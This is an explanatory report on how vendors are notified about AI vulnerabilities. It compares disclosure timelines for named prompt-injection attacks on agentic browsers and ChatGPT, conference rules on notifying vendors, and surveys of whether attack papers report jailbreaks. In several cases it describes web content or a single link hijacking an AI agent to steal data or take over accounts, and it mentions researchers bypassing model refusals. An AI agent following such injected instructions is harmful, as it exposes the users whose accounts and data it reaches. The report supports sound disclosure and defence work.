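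Zenity (2026) announced the Comet findings on 3 March, 17 days before Black Hat's call for proposals closed. In the announcement, Zenity said that the problem also affected other agentic browsers and described a second attack, which used Comet to take over a victim's account with the password manager 1Password. Zenity had also notified 1Password, which attributed the root cause to Perplexity's browser.

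Bargury and Stav Cohen, a co-author of the Gemini calendar paper, presented the full set at Black Hat on 5 August 2026, 287 days after the first report to Perplexity. They showed attacks on Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. The Comet finding had already been published, but the talk also included a lot of new material, and Black Hat's preference for new work allows that combination.

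CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that Zenity told all five companies before publishing. Some issued fixes, and others argued that the browsers were working as intended. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* lists the notifications by attack. It reports that Zenity told Perplexity, Google and Microsoft about attacks that reached developer tools on the victim's machine, but gives no dates. It names no individual vendor as notified of an attack that planted false entries in the browser's history.

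Perplexity's fix was also incomplete. The company had blocked Comet's agent from opening local files, the kind of hard boundary Zenity recommends. Zenity bypassed the block in January, as the timeline shows, and then found another way around it. It reported the additional bypasses to Perplexity.

### Were Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas still unpatched?

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, which covered the August release, reported that the flaws in two of the five browsers "remain unpatched". Zenity had reported the Claude in Chrome findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classed them as "informative", a label bug bounty programmes use for reports they find useful but don't treat as vulnerabilities needing a fix. Zenity had reported the Atlas findings to OpenAI in January, and OpenAI acknowledged them. But SecurityWeek saw no easy patch, because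 the attack uses the browser's main feature, reading web content and acting on it across the sites where the user is logged in.

The other accounts fit this. Zenity's overview credits Perplexity with a fix but says only that Zenity disclosed its findings to Anthropic and OpenAI. But all of this comes from Zenity, and SecurityWeek quotes neither vendor. A year earlier, SecurityWeek reported Zenity's claim that Salesforce wouldn't fix its flaw, and Salesforce then said it had already fixed it weeks before. The flaws were probably still open on 5 August, but nobody outside Zenity has confirmed this.

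Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes Atlas as the most hardened agentic browser Zenity had tested, with no access to local files and with confirmation steps before sensitive actions. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, Atlas was scheduled to stop working on 9 August, four days after the talk. But OpenAI was moving the same capabilities into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, where the attacks may or may not work.

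ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) relayed a warning from Zenity on 7 January about the extension's general design, which let web content influence it while it had access to a user's accounts. A demonstrated attack, in which one malicious email led to the takeover of the victim's Slack and X accounts, came out in August.

### AI flaws published without a conference talk

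Security companies also publish AI flaws on their own websites all year round, and these make a rough comparison group.

The ShadowPrompt attack let any website send instructions to Anthropic's Claude browser extension as though the user had typed them. It combined an overly trusting setting in the extension with a bug in a component from Arkose Labs. Koi, a company that monitors browser extensions, discovered the attack and reported it to Anthropic on 26 December 2025. Anthropic confirmed it the next day and fixed the extension on 15 January 2026. Anthropic closed the report, then reopened it because people with older versions were still exposed. Koi told Arkose Labs on 3 February, and Arkose Labs fixed its bug 16 days later. Koi published its findings on 26 March, 90 days after its first report to Anthropic, or 89 days if the report was made on 27 December, as The Hacker News (2026) states.

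Radware, which sells network and application security products, found two attacks, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, that let an attacker steal data through ChatGPT. It told OpenAI about ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI confirmed on 3 September that it had resolved the problem, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click*. Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak on 18 September. Eight days later, the company reported ZombieAgent to OpenAI, having developed it partly from what it learned from ShadowLeak. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses to carry stolen data, but Radware found a way to leak the data without altering them.

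Radware's *ZombieAgent* gives the dates for that second attack. Bugcrowd reproduced it within four days and passed it to OpenAI. About a month later, Radware asked for an update and Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware (2026) published on 8 January. Radware promised to release the complete research after its webinar on 20 January, so disclosure outside a conference can still be timed around an event.

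**AgentForger.** Zenity found that a single link could create an AI agent inside a victim's organisation, with access to the victim's email and files. Zenity says in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) that it told OpenAI on 4 June 2026 and that OpenAI fixed the problem within four days by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity published on 23 July, 13 days before it presented PleaseFix at Black Hat, so AgentForger is a poor example of a flaw published independently of a conference.

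All four had been fixed before publication, but flaws published outside conferences are not always fixed first. In July 2026, Manifold Security published two flaws in the same Claude extension that it considered unpatched. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, the vulnerable code had not changed through eight updates.

### The notice periods side by side

If only the month of a report is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible periods. Periods in the last column start from the vendor's most recent fix before publication.

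| Finding and vendor told | Report | Fix | First detailed publication | Notice period | Days from fix to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Released at a conference** | | | | | |
| Gemini invitations, Google | 22 Feb 2025 | By 26 June 2025 | Aug 2025 | About 165 days | About 41 or more |
| AgentFlayer, Salesforce | Unknown | 11 July 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | Unknown | 26 |
| AgentFlayer, other vendors | Unknown | Varies | 6 Aug 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
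| PleaseFix, Anthropic | Dec 2025 and Jan 2026 | None reported | 5 Aug 2026 | 186–247 days | No fix |
| PleaseFix, OpenAI | Jan 2026 | None reported | 5 Aug 2026 | 186–216 days | No fix |
| **Published outside a conference** | | | | | |
| PleaseFix, Perplexity (file theft) | 22 Oct 2025 | 11 Feb 2026 | 3 Mar 2026 | 132 days | 20 |
| ShadowPrompt, Anthropic | 26 Dec 2025 | 15 Jan 2026 | 26 Mar 2026 | 90 days | 70 |
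| ShadowPrompt, Arkose Labs | 3 Feb 2026 | 19 Feb 2026 | 26 Mar 2026 | 51 days | 35 |
| ShadowLeak, OpenAI | June 2025 | By 3 Sept 2025 | 18 Sept 2025 | 80–109 days | About 15 |
| ZombieAgent, OpenAI | 26 Sept 2025 | 16 Dec 2025 | 8 Jan 2026 | 104 days | 23 |
| AgentForger, OpenAI | 4 June 2026 | By 8 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 49 days | 45 |

Vendors in the conference cases had more notice than vendors in the other cases because the researchers reported the flaws between December and February, and the conferences are in August. None of the conference cases involves a last-minute July report, which DEF CON's late calls for submissions allow.

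The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI depend on what counts as the first public account. If Zenity's January warning counts, Anthropic had at most a few weeks. Similarly, attackers could learn from the March announcement that browsers other than Comet had the same kind of weakness.

### Do fixes cluster before the talk?

If vendors time their fixes to the talk, they should fix a flaw reported in February and one reported in May both in July. If they work at their own pace, they should fix the February flaw about three months before the May one. Determining which is true requires many flaws with known report and fix dates.

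The conference cases include one such pair of dates, and even there only the latest possible date of Google's fix is known. A gap of a few weeks between fix and publication seems to be normal, with or without a conference. Salesforce's fix came 26 days before the talk and looks timed for August, but OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent 23 days before publication with no conference ahead, and Perplexity's second fix came 20 days before Zenity's blog post. For flaws published outside conferences, the gap may reflect the researcher's timing more than the vendor's, because researchers often choose the publication date after seeing the fix.

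The type of flaw seems to matter more. OpenAI took at most four days to repair AgentForger, and Anthropic took 20 to repair its part of ShadowPrompt. Both were ordinary software mistakes, a link that carried too much and a check that accepted too many websites. Prompt injections took longer. OpenAI took 81 days on ZombieAgent and between 65 and 94 on ShadowLeak, while Perplexity took 93 to produce a first attempt at a fix. Google took up to 124 days on the Gemini invitations. By these numbers, Google was no faster despite the upcoming talk, but it was defending against 14 attacks across several products and may have finished well before its June statement. Google says the coming disclosure sped up its work, which could still be true.

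A talk does not always lead to a quick fix. On 10 December 2024, the security company Tenable reported to OpenAI a way around one of ChatGPT's link checks. Another researcher described a similar bypass at Black Hat Europe that month and in a later blog post, so a version of the method was public while Tenable's report was pending. Tenable's advisory still lists no deployed solution.

Even if Zenity had given Anthropic eight months' warning of a talk, it would not have helped with the Claude in Chrome report. Anthropic's label for the report may explain why, since a deadline only speeds up a vendor that intends to fix the flaw.

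### Did publication wait for the stage?

Zenity's handling of Comet suggests that it did not always save its findings for Black Hat. It had a confirmed fix on 13 February and published 18 days later, five months before the August conference.

Zenity handled Claude in Chrome and Atlas differently. Under the 90-day limit it first gave Perplexity, it would have published the details by 1 May at the latest. It published them at Black Hat, at least 96 days later. If Anthropic had already classed the report as informative, Zenity wasn't waiting for it to finish a fix. The talk is the most likely reason for the delay, but there are other possible reasons. Zenity was still sending findings to Anthropic in January, and it may also have wanted to present all the browsers together or hoped that OpenAI would find a fix.

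By waiting for its talk, Zenity risked another company publishing similar findings first. On 24 June, six weeks before the talk, the security company LayerX published its own way of tricking AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into ignoring their safeguards (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). Manifold published its findings on the Claude extension in July. Neither seems to have been close enough to Zenity's findings to spoil the talk.

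The reason for AgentForger's timing is less clear. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on its own servers by 8 June, so users had nothing to install, yet Zenity waited about 45 days to publish. It may have needed the time to write up a dozen demonstrations. It may also have wanted attention in late July, when journalists are preparing their Black Hat coverage. The delay did no obvious harm to users because the flaw was already fixed, but withholding details of an unfixed flaw raises harder questions.

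Google had defences against the Gemini attacks in place by 26 June, and the researchers spoke in August. It is unclear whether they were ready to publish in June or spent the weeks in between finishing the paper.

### Who chose these cases

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Zenity reported AgentFlayer, PleaseFix and AgentForger, and Radware reported ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. Koi ends its account of ShadowPrompt by inviting readers to book a demo. The Gemini team is a partial exception, since Nassi and Cohen gave university affiliations and only Yair worked at a security company, SafeBreach.

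Black Hat is a valuable marketplace for such companies. In the week of the PleaseFix talk, Zenity announced $125 million in new funding, launched a free service for testing AI agents' add-ons, and gave three official briefings as well as talks at its booth. Forrester, a market research firm, complained after the 2026 event that AI and "freshly funded marketing budgets" had crowded out familiar risks.

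A commercial motive doesn't make the dates false, and vendors can dispute them in public, as Salesforce disputed Zenity's account of its response. Missing cases are a greater problem, because a security company has little reason to publicise a weak finding, or one that a vendor fixed before anyone could build a good demonstration. The company can also choose how much of the timeline to publish. Zenity lists its exchanges with Perplexity almost meeting by meeting, but press coverage gives only the month for its reports to Anthropic and OpenAI.

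It's hard to guess which way this selection biases the results. A security company may like to show that a vendor responded promptly to its research, which would overrepresent fixes made just before the talk. Or it may prefer to present an unfixed flaw, which makes a better case for buying its product. Zenity has presented both promptly fixed and unfixed flaws.

The disclosure answers on Black Hat's submission forms would probably provide better data. If Black Hat published the notification date and patch status for every accepted talk, with names removed, anyone could check whether fixes cluster before the conference.

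## What conferences require authors to tell vendors

Black Hat asks speakers whether they have told the vendor about a flaw, but sets no deadline for doing so. Some academic security conferences set a deadline and can reject a paper whose authors miss it. Others ask authors only to describe how they plan to tell the vendor, or to discuss the ethics of their work in general. At least one has no written rule. Organisers put these rules in the call for papers and often change them from year to year. In these documents, "disclosing" a vulnerability usually means telling the vendor privately.

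### S&P: no later than the rebuttal deadline

S&P sets the clearest deadline for telling vendors. For the 2027 symposium, IEEE strongly recommends that authors tell the vendor before they submit the paper. Authors who haven't done so must explain why in the submission, set out their plan, and tell the vendor by the rebuttal deadline. If they can't meet that deadline, they must email the programme chairs as soon as possible, and the chairs allow more time only in exceptional situations. IEEE had the same rule for 2026.

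S&P does not accept papers conditionally, so reviewers can't approve a paper because its authors promise to notify the vendor later. For that reason, IEEE lets reviewers reject a paper if its authors haven't notified the vendor. IEEE doesn't allow withdrawals after authors receive their reviews, so they can't withdraw at that point to avoid rejection.

In the 2026 edition, a vendor told on the day rebuttals were due had 53 days before the final paper was due in the first cycle and 59 in the second. Authors could keep exchanging messages with reviewers for a few more days, until 29 August 2025 in the first cycle and 23 February 2026 in the second. If the end of that exchange counts as the deadline for telling vendors, a vendor told then had 49 days in the first cycle and 53 in the second.

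The figures for 2027 should be similar. SSLab's *Conference Deadlines* (2026), an unofficial list from a security lab at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, gives 11 September 2026 and 5 March 2027 as the decision dates. In 2026, rebuttals were due 15 and 20 days before the decisions. If that spacing holds and authors hand in their final versions within the month that IEEE allows, a vendor told on the last day gets about 45 days in the first cycle and 51 in the second. But IEEE also specified one month for 2026 and set the deadlines 38 and 39 days after the decisions, so 53 and 59 days are just as plausible.

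A notice period of seven or eight weeks is much shorter than Project Zero's traditional 90 days, but it will seem fairly ordinary compared with the shorter policy deadlines that take effect in 2027.

However, the rule sets a deadline for telling the vendor but no minimum notice before publication. Because authors may post preprints during review, a team could email the vendor on the day of the rebuttal deadline and post the paper the next morning. Reviewers could still object, since IEEE also expects authors to avoid "gratuitous harm to affected users".

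An extension from the chairs can also hurt the vendor, because it lets the authors report the flaw later. Unless publication is also delayed, the vendor has less time to respond before the flaw becomes public. An extension may still make sense if, for example, the authors can't work out whom to tell.

The deadline does not bind authors whose papers S&P has already rejected. In the first cycle for 2026, early rejections went out on 21 July, five weeks before rebuttals were due. A team rejected that day that had put off telling the vendor faced no further penalty from S&P for staying silent. Requiring authors to notify the vendor before submission would solve this, because the vendor would learn of the flaw even if the paper was rejected.

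### USENIX Security: compulsory in 2025, optional in 2027

USENIX adopted roughly that rule in the ethics guidelines for its 2025 symposium. It expected authors to notify the responsible parties as soon as they discovered a vulnerability, unless they had strong reasons not to. It reasoned that publishing before the vendor knows puts people at risk, and so does keeping quiet, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. The vendor also needs time to develop a fix.

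Authors who wanted to submit before telling the vendor had to argue that the delay was best for users or for people in general. Wanting to wait for the committee's decision on the paper would hardly qualify. The committee could reject the paper or ask for a revision if the authors had neither told the vendor before submitting nor made a convincing case for waiting.

The 2025 symposium also required every paper to include an ethics section, even if it reported no flaw in anyone's product. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, report that over 20% of papers were rejected in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked this section. That figure presumably covers only papers turned away before full review, since a conference of this standing eventually rejects most submissions.

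For 2026 the organisers kept the requirement and made it more detailed. In USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), authors had to provide an appendix of up to a page with a stakeholder analysis, or justify using another method. The analysis had four parts:

- **Stakeholders.** Authors list everyone whom the research or its publication may affect, including companies, society at large and the research team.
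- **Impacts.** They describe possible harms and violations of rights, and name the ethical principles they are using.
- **Mitigations.** They say what they did to reduce the harms and which harms remain.
- **Decision.** They explain why they went ahead with the research, and separately why they decided to publish it.

If an attack makes an AI assistant leak emails, the stakeholders would include the vendor, its customers and the people who wrote to those customers. Telling the vendor would be one mitigation. If the vendor could only partly fix the problem, the authors would have to admit that some risk remained and explain why they were publishing anyway.

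USENIX kept the passage on notifying vendors almost word for word, and added that authors should state whom they had told and what happened as a result. At registration, authors had to attest that they had read the guidelines and believed their work and their plans for it were ethical. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the ethics appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled.

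The appendix became optional for 2027. USENIX still strongly encourages authors to write one, and reviewers still evaluate the ethics of every paper. USENIX now expects most cases to be straightforward and wants to save the effort for research with new or substantial risks. If a paper's discussion of ethics is inadequate, the organisers may ask the authors for more.

The 2027 call also has no notification rule of its own, a less conspicuous change that may matter more to vendors. The expectation that authors tell the vendor at once appears only in the 2026 guidelines, which the 2027 call refers authors to for examples and methods of analysis. A reviewer can still ask whether the vendor knows, and the committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. But an author who reads only the 2027 call won't find a warning that staying silent until submission could get the paper rejected.

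The table compares the two conferences' 2026 rules. It assumes authors posted no preprint and told the vendor on the last day allowed without special permission or a justified delay.

| Conference and cycle | Last day to tell the vendor | Paper published | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026, cycle 1 | 26 August 2025 (submission) | After 15 January 2026 | At least about 142 days |
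| USENIX Security 2026, cycle 2 | 5 February 2026 (submission) | 12 August 2026 | 188 days |
| S&P 2026, first cycle | 25 August 2025 (rebuttal) | About 17 October 2025 | 53 days |
| S&P 2026, second cycle | 17 February 2026 (rebuttal) | About 17 April 2026 | 59 days |

Most of the difference comes from whether the cut-off is submission or rebuttal. In the second cycle, USENIX's later publication also adds several weeks.

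### What other conferences ask

Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers they could still find from ten security and privacy conferences between 2018 and 2026. They checked whether organisers required authors to report flaws, and whether any such rule covered privacy problems as well as security vulnerabilities. Most calls contained no specific requirement.

Throughout the period, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) has asked authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability to discuss how they will disclose it responsibly. NDSS added a reference to ethics review in 2025 and expanded its ethics section for 2026. ACSAC, a conference on applied computer security, had no ethics rule until 2023, when it began asking authors how they planned to tell the owners of an affected system before publication.

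CCS, the main security conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had one general sentence on ethics until 2025. For 2026 it requires an ethics section in papers that raise ethical concerns, including those that analyze real-world vulnerabilities. Authors must weigh risks against benefits and describe how they reduced harm. CCS mentions responsible disclosure as an example, so authors could presumably comply another way.

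| What authors must do | Conferences |
|---|---|
| Tell the vendor by a set point, unless they justify a delay | S&P 2026 and 2027; USENIX Security 2025 and 2026 |
| Describe their plans for telling the vendor | NDSS 2026; ACSAC 2023–2025; RAID 2019–2025 |
| Consider or discuss ethics, with no explicit duty to tell the vendor | CCS 2026; Euro S&P 2026; Asia CCS 2026; PETS 2026; USENIX Security 2027 (written discussion optional) |
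| Nothing on ethics or disclosure | ESORICS 2026 |

(RAID covers research on attacks and intrusions, PETS covers privacy technologies, and ESORICS is a general European security conference. Euro S&P and Asia CCS are regional sister events of S&P and CCS.)

Koch and colleagues open by calling responsible disclosure a requirement of peer review at all major security venues. Their survey doesn't support this claim if it refers to written rules. Reviewers may expect disclosure, but an author new to the field can't look up an unwritten expectation. Koch and colleagues also describe USENIX's recent rules as general in tone, but the 2025 and 2026 guidelines contain a passage on vulnerabilities and a threat of rejection.

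Two conferences have recently removed explicit wording about telling vendors, so the rules have not simply become stricter over time. Euro S&P asked authors to follow responsible disclosure practices from 2022 to 2025, but dropped the phrase when it shortened its ethics section for 2026. USENIX removed its wording for 2027.

Neither Koch and colleagues nor Hantke and colleagues surveyed the machine-learning and language-processing conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL, where many papers on jailbreaks appear. Those conferences have relied mostly on general codes of ethics, checklists and impact statements. These suit broad questions about bias or misuse, which an author can answer without writing to a vendor. SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, covers both security and machine learning. IEEE based S&P's 2027 policy on authors' use of generative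 AI on SaTML's policy, and SaTML could similarly adopt a notification deadline from S&P.

### How research ethics committees enforce the rules

Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from USENIX Security, S&P, NDSS and CCS, the oldest from 1998, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to mention research ethics in its call, in a single sentence in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and S&P and CCS in 2017.

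Programme committees could once fit into one room and discuss every paper, and members raised ethical worries as they went, but the conferences grew too large for this. There was also a scandal in 2021, when S&P accepted a paper by University of Minnesota researchers who had deliberately submitted vulnerable code changes to the Linux kernel without the maintainers' consent. Nine of the interviewees mentioned it when explaining why ethics had become more important, although one senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way. S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022. NDSS now has one too, while CCS leaves ethics questions to the chairs of each subject track.

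A research ethics committee usually sees a paper only if a reviewer flags it. One or two members then read how the authors handled the issue and ask them questions through the submission website, which keeps the authors anonymous. The committee makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide whether to accept the paper. In a few cases, chairs have published a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics attached.

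Suppose a reviewer at S&P reads a paper on stealing data through a chatbot and flags that it doesn't mention the vendor. A committee member then asks the authors whether the company knows. If they write to the company before the rebuttal deadline and tell the committee, the problem is probably solved. Interviewees distinguished a missing notification, which authors can often fix during the rebuttal, from the mistreatment of people in an experiment, which can't be undone. One ethics committee chair nonetheless supported rejecting papers for disclosure failures if the call had stated the rule explicitly.

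S&P's rebuttal rules could cause problems for authors who wait until the rebuttal to notify a vendor. For 2027, IEEE assigns each paper an interactive or non-interactive rebuttal, and it immediately rejects papers whose authors put new material in a non-interactive one. It would be unreasonable to count a statement that the vendor has been notified as new material, but authors who have left notification this late would be wise to check with the chairs.

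The system depends heavily on reviewers noticing a problem. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees worried that reviewers absorbed in the technical content would miss ethical issues, and one suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers. For vendor notification, an easier remedy is to ask every author on the submission form whether the paper reports a flaw in somebody's product and, if so, when they told the vendor.

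Committees at different conferences can also disagree. One interviewee had seen a paper that one of the four conferences rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. The interviewees mostly liked the idea of a single committee for all four, rating it 4 out of 5 on average, but they doubted that anyone could staff it on such tight timetables.

### Do the rules cover AI flaws?

Most of these rules are written for product defects that a manufacturer can repair. AI flaws often don't fit that description, so authors have to decide for themselves what the rules require.

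**Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?** IEEE's rule for S&P covers software flaws, hardware weaknesses and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems". A public chatbot is deployed, but a small model trained for an experiment is not. It is less clear that a jailbreak is a vulnerability, because the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is its user and doesn't break into anyone's account. OpenAI excludes some general bypasses of its content policy from its safety bug bounty.

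But a jailbroken model's output, such as malware or instructions for a scam, may harm other people. USENIX asks for papers on machine-learning attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, and describes prompt injection attacks as vulnerabilities of systems based on machine learning. It doesn't say the same of jailbreaks in particular, but it would be odd to consider them worth publishing without also treating them as flaws to report.

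Authors should therefore assume that the rules cover a jailbreak that works on a public service. Reporting it takes little work, and the vendor can decide not to act. An author who wrongly assumes that the rules don't cover it could have the paper rejected.

If a model reproduces someone's phone number from its training data, it harms that person's privacy, though the model may otherwise be working normally. Koch and colleagues assume that a rule about "vulnerabilities" covers only security, because not every privacy problem is a vulnerability. On that reading, S&P's deadline might not apply. But researchers extract training data with a deliberate attack, which makes the leak much more like a security flaw than, say, a website's unlawful cookie banner is. USENIX's 2026 guidelines avoid most of the difficulty because they count violations of people's rights as harms.

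**Who is the vendor of an open-weight model?** The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download it and run it on their own computers. Other companies may then build products on it or sell access to it. Koch and colleagues distinguish four groups whom a researcher may need to notify about a flaw, and these can be applied to AI:

| Group | For an open-weight model | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
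| Supplier of the faulty part | The company that trained the model | Train and release a safer version |
| Developer of the product | A company whose chatbot uses the model | Add filters or switch models |
| Platform that distributes it | A website that hosts the download | Post a warning or remove the file |
| Authorities | A national security agency | Warn and coordinate the others |

The company that trained the model is the natural first contact because only its fix is likely to reach most of the products built on the model, though no vendor can recall copies that people have already downloaded. But if the authors demonstrated the attack on a particular company's chatbot, the chatbot's users are at risk now, and the chatbot company may be able to add a filter long before a new model is ready. IEEE refers to "vendors of affected systems, and other stakeholders", so telling only the model's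 developer may not be enough.

Some attacks work on nearly every large language model, but IEEE doesn't say whether authors must tell every provider. Its plural "vendors" suggests that they should tell more than one. If a team tests an attack on five commercial services and it works on four, it seems reasonable to expect the team to tell those four. The team can't know whether the attack works on services it never tried, and may not know that some of them exist.

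For flaws that affect many vendors, USENIX suggests going through an organisation that coordinates disclosure, such as CISA, instead of or in addition to contacting the companies directly. This saves the authors from writing dozens of emails, and a company may take a government agency more seriously than a doctoral student. But telling more people makes a leak more likely, and the slowest company may still have no fix when the paper comes out. None of these conferences sets a longer notice period for such flaws.

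In 2025 and 2026, USENIX expected authors to report vulnerabilities "as soon as they are discovered". That moment is clear for a coding error that produces the same result every time, but less clear for a flaw in a language model, which may respond differently to the same prompt. An attack that succeeds once in 50 attempts in March may succeed half the time by May, after the authors have improved it. In their outline of the process, Koch and colleagues put reproducing a flaw before reporting it. By that standard, the team should write to the vendor once the attack works often enough for the vendor to reproduce it, even if the success rate is still much too low to impress reviewers.

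### Do detailed rules encourage box-ticking?

A former programme chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the compulsory ethics section, mainly because organisers enforced it by rejecting papers without review. Another senior researcher feared that strict enforcement would lead authors to do the minimum, just as complicated password rules led people to reuse weak passwords.

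There is some evidence that this has happened. Two junior researchers said they copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. Six interviewees thought some kinds of work, such as cryptography or analyzing code on one's own computer, didn't need a long discussion. Two questioned whether the effort was worthwhile when so few papers had ever raised serious concerns. Half complained that conferences changed their guidelines every year, and USENIX Security has changed its approach for each of its last three editions.

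Supporters reply that the authors who most need the section would skip it if it were optional. One interviewee said the worst problems come from papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". More than half of the interviewees said writing the section helped them reflect on their work. The section also takes little effort for most papers, because authors with nothing to discuss can explain why in a few sentences. A senior researcher expected the copying to fade as people got used to the requirement.

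Hantke and colleagues side with the supporters. They recommend compulsory sections with clearly defined exceptions, and suggest turning the four parts of USENIX's stakeholder analysis into a short checklist that authors could use to see whether they qualify for an exception. One of them, Ben Stock, co-chaired USENIX's 2026 symposium, which had the compulsory appendix, so they are not entirely outsiders. Their study also interviewed only twenty volunteers, so it can't show how common either view is, and people who agree to a long interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. USENIX had already made the appendix optional by July 2026, four months before the study was due to appear at CCS.

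The complaint is much stronger against ethics essays than against notification rules. An author can fill a page with borrowed sentences about stakeholders without having thought about any of them, but the date the author emailed the vendor is a fact. An author who hasn't sent the email must admit it or lie, and the vendor can expose the lie once the paper is public. Even an author who sends the email only to comply with the rule gives the vendor a chance to start on a repair.

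USENIX could have made the essay optional for 2027 but still required authors to state in one line whom they had told and when. That would have removed most of the paperwork researchers disliked and kept the part most useful to vendors.

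## Whether authors of attack papers notify the vendors

In ordinary security research, most authors who find flaws in a product say they told the vendor. Authors who attack language models say this far less often. Part of the gap is real, but the surveys widened it by counting papers that had no vendor to notify.

### What the surveys found

Three groups of researchers have searched papers for statements about disclosure. They could count only the disclosures that papers mentioned, so an author who emailed a vendor without saying so in the paper is counted as not having notified anyone.

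Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024 and taken from the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing. They checked the sections where authors usually mention disclosure and, if they found nothing there, searched the whole text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". None of the 80 teams reported telling a vendor, although some had attacked commercial models, including OpenAI's, whose vendors would have been easy to identify.

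Zero out of 80 overstates the problem, because many of the teams attacked models they had trained themselves or older public ones such as BERT and RoBERTa, and some papers only proposed a defence. Lent and colleagues also searched for papers by pairing "security" with words such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", but not with "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", so they probably missed much of the research on chatbots, where the question of notifying a vendor comes up most. A fair rate would count only the papers that attacked a product a vendor still maintained, and there must be far fewer than 80 of those.

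Koch and colleagues sampled 23 security papers that went looking for flaws, published from 2018 to 2025 at the same ten conferences whose calls for papers they had studied. Sixteen teams told everyone responsible for the flaws, one told some of them, and six didn't report telling anyone. Of those six, one explained that the flaws were already fixed in the newest version of the software, and another that it couldn't identify the owners of anonymous programs on a blockchain. The other four gave no reason.

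Privacy researchers behaved differently. Of 19 privacy papers, four reported telling everyone responsible, three reported telling some, and 12 did not report telling anyone. Koch and colleagues had searched for papers that mentioned privacy laws and violations, so many of these papers concerned apps and websites that seemed to break the law. Reporting such violations to the authorities could lead to a fine, so one team told only the developers.

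These are small samples. Even if the 23 security papers were a random selection, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 84%. They weren't quite random, because Koch and colleagues took one paper a year from each group of conferences with similar disclosure rules, whatever the group's size. Judging by their titles, none of the 23 papers attacked an AI model.

Koch and colleagues doubt that many authors notify vendors without mentioning it, since some privacy authors did mention it. That isn't strong evidence, because a survey like this can't detect notifications that authors don't mention.

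*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on offensive agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a computer break-in. Only one team found a new software vulnerability, and it told the vendor. Nine teams got past a model's refusal to help with hacking, and none reported telling the model's provider. Three other teams contacted a provider about dangerous abilities they had seen during testing.

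Happe classified the papers, discussed the hard cases with Cito, and had two language models classify them again as a check. Researchers were already working around refusals in the two earliest papers in the sample, one of which Happe and Cito wrote.

| Survey and type of paper | Papers | Told everyone responsible | Told some | No report of telling anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues, language security | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
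| Koch and colleagues, security | 23 | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| Koch and colleagues, privacy | 19 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Happe and Cito, new software vulnerability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Happe and Cito, bypassed a model's refusals | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the difference comes from what the authors thought they had found. In the security papers that Koch and colleagues sampled, a flaw in someone's product was usually the main result, or proof that a new tool for finding flaws worked. For a team building an offensive agent, getting past a refusal is only a step before the experiment, so the team rewords its instructions until the model complies and then moves on. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see these bypasses as a by-product that isn't worth reporting. Their sample slightly supports this, since the one team that found an ordinary vulnerability did report it.

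Conference rules may also have contributed. Lent and colleagues studied papers from language-processing venues, which don't have a notification deadline like S&P's, so reviewers there were probably less likely to ask about notification.

Vendors were slow to invite reports about how their models behave. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, traced changes in AI companies' disclosure policies back to 2018. Three companies made changes concerning AI flaws in 2021 and 2022 combined, seven in 2023, and at least 20 in 2024. Three-quarters of the papers in the language-security survey date from 2023 or earlier, when hardly any company had published a policy asking for such reports, though authors could still have written to a general security address.

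None of the surveys separates out the papers that matter most to AI vendors today, those whose main result is an attack on a named, hosted model. For these papers, the best evidence is what individual authors have written about their own disclosures.

### What authors did in four cases

Lent and colleagues had to look outside their sample for a good example of notifying a vendor. They chose *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) by Carlini and colleagues, who reported a flaw to OpenAI and released their paper after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

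McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that someone watching encrypted internet traffic could often tell whether a person was discussing a particular sensitive topic with a chatbot. They began notifying vendors in June 2025 and held the paper until November, which gave the vendors between 124 and 182 days. They write that they notified 28 providers, but their results cover 28 models from only 11 providers, so 28 is probably the number of models.

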